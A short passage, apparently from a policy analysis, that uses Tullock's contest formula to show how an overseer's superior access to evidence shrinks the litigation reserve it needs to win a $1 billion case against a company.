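The size of the litigation reserve depends even more on the overseer's legal powers. Suppose a company could lose $1 billion in a case and chooses its spending by Tullock's formula. If the overseer's evidence is ten times as effective per dollar as the company's, a $50 million reserve gives the overseer a 71% chance of winning, although the company would spend about $207 million. Without that advantage, the overseer would need $500 million for the same chance. The extra $450 million exceeds the entire high budget, so an overseer without good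 access to evidence could need more money for one lawsuit than for all its other work.
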